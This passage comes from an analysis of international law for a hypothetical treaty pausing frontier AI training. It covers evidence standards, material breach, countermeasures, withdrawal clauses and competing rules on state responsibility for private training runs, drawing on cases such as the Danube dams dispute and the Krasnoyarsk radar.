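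An accuser may also be unable to get the best evidence. Serbia gave the Court minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out as military secrets. Bosnia asked the Court to obtain the full text and to make Serbia disprove its responsibility. The Court did not order Serbia to produce the text and said only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions. A government accused of directing a training run would probably hold the decisive files too.

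A charge that a government had secretly ordered a dangerous run would probably count as exceptionally grave, though a charge of careless supervision might not. Proving either would take far more than a 23% probability.

Intelligence agencies work to a lower standard because they advise leaders who may have to act before anyone can be certain. In 2011 Barack Obama ordered the raid that killed Osama bin Laden although his advisers' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the house reportedly ranged from 40% to 95%. By the same logic, it makes sense to respond to a 23% chance of state direction if ignoring a state-directed run would do at least 3.4 times as much harm as responding to a run the state had not directed. A government that feared falling permanently behind might well judge the difference to be that large, at least for a modest response such as preparing its own clusters to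 restart.

A government might do something drastic on weak evidence. In 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq was expanding its chemical and biological weapons programmes, and they were wrong. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires only "credible evidence" before a Party may take protective action, which can include military strikes. That standard seems reasonable for demanding an inspection but much too low for bombing a data centre.

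### What may the other side do?

The lawful response depends on whether a state is at fault. If a government directed the training run or broke its duty to prevent it, the other Party may be able to suspend the pause as well as claim reparation. If no state breached an obligation, the other Party has very few options unless the agreement provides some.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets one party to a two-state treaty suspend or end it, wholly or in part, after a "material breach" by the other. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, however little harm it does. A directed run slightly over the limit would therefore probably qualify even if the model turned out to be useless, but a report that arrived a day late probably would not. In a pause among more than two states, a Party could suspend its own obligations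 if one member's breach radically changed everyone's position, which is likely under a reciprocal agreement. The Party would normally have to give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

Suspension is usually the better choice, since the two sides can restore a suspended pause without negotiating a new one. They can also keep the pause in force while they resolve an alleged violation. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited. It demanded that Moscow dismantle the radar but stayed in the treaty. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down.

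A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state takes to make another state comply with its obligations. It must be proportionate, and a state may take it only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act. A state that acts on a mistaken accusation does so at its own risk. If the United States resumed training as a countermeasure because of the loan in the earlier example, and the Chinese government turned out not to be responsible, the United States would be in breach.

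A dispute over dams on the Danube shows how such claims can go wrong. Hungary abandoned work on a joint project with Czechoslovakia in 1989 and announced in May 1992 that their treaty was over. Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had acted too early to rely on the diversion as a material breach, and it rejected Hungary's argument that circumstances had fundamentally changed. It also held that the diversion was not a proportionate countermeasure. Both sides had broken the treaty, but it was still in force. A pause could likewise remain in force while both governments trained frontier models.

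Changed circumstances would be a weak basis for leaving the pause after a private run. As Finke notes, Article 62 of the Vienna Convention requires that the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and that the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A rival company's new model makes keeping the pause less attractive but does not change what a government must do to keep it. A Party also cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach.

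Omitting a withdrawal clause would not solve the problem. Under Article 56, which Finke also discusses, a party generally cannot leave a treaty without such a clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. The two governments could still end the pause by mutual consent, but one of them might refuse.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the usual arms control clause allowing withdrawal for extraordinary events, but a withdrawing Party must give 12 months' notice and remove its large AI clusters from its territory or permanently disable them. Withdrawal would therefore be of little use to a government that wanted to match a rival company's new model. The draft is more flexible about breaches. Its Executive Council could order extra monitoring, require a Party to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

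An agreed exit condition would be more useful for a run that is nobody's fault. Like the naval escalator clause, it could permit a limited response without either side having to accuse the other of a breach.

### The case against each rule

Strict responsibility punishes careful governments for bad luck. Its defenders can reply that a finding of breach need not end the pause. After a first offence, for example, a government might only have to delete the model and accept more inspections. But a milder penalty also gives governments less reason to police. In the numerical example, policing stops being worthwhile once the loss from a finding of breach falls below about 67.

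Another objection is that strict responsibility favours states with tighter control of their firms. If China could cut the yearly chance of a private run to 1% while the United States could only reach 5%, then over ten years China would face about a 10% chance of a finding against it and the United States about 40%. American negotiators would have good reason to resist a deal with that rule.

One reply is that the United States already supervises some private companies very closely. Its nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, according to Scher and colleagues. Another is that a lenient rule could favour a controlling state even more. If governments answered only for runs they directed, a government that could give orders in private would be the hardest to catch, because the accuser would have to find the order. Strict responsibility removes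 that requirement. The objection is still fair where tight control does prevent more runs, but it does not justify the lenient rule.

If a state is responsible only for the training runs it directs, it has an incentive to use companies as cover. One defence of this rule is that a government that considers frontier training dangerous has its own reasons to stop private runs, whatever the treaty requires. This defence is persuasive if both governments mainly fear losing control of AI. But if they mainly fear losing to each other, each may be glad to see its own companies pull ahead.

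The reasonable-steps rule depends on evidence that the accused government holds, and "reasonable" is vague. An agreement could list the required steps and make the government show that it took them. An inspector could then check, for example, whether officials had visited every large cluster that year. A government could still complete every step without trying hard to find violations, so the tribunal would need some freedom to consider evidence beyond the list.

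Under halt on notice, the warning may come too late, because a large rented cluster could take less than a day to pass the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. A higher limit would allow more time for a warning. The rule could also require the government to secure the weights and stop the company from using the model if the warning arrived after the run had finished. The accuser may also have to reveal secret sources to give a useful warning.

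Another advantage of this rule is that the government's response is evidence of whether it directed the run. Suppose a government that directed a run would refuse to halt it in 90% of cases, and one that did not would refuse in 10%. If the accuser starts from the 23% in the loan example, a refusal raises the probability of state direction to 73%, and a prompt halt lowers it to 3%. A guilty government could halt the run to look innocent, but the other side would still get the run stopped.
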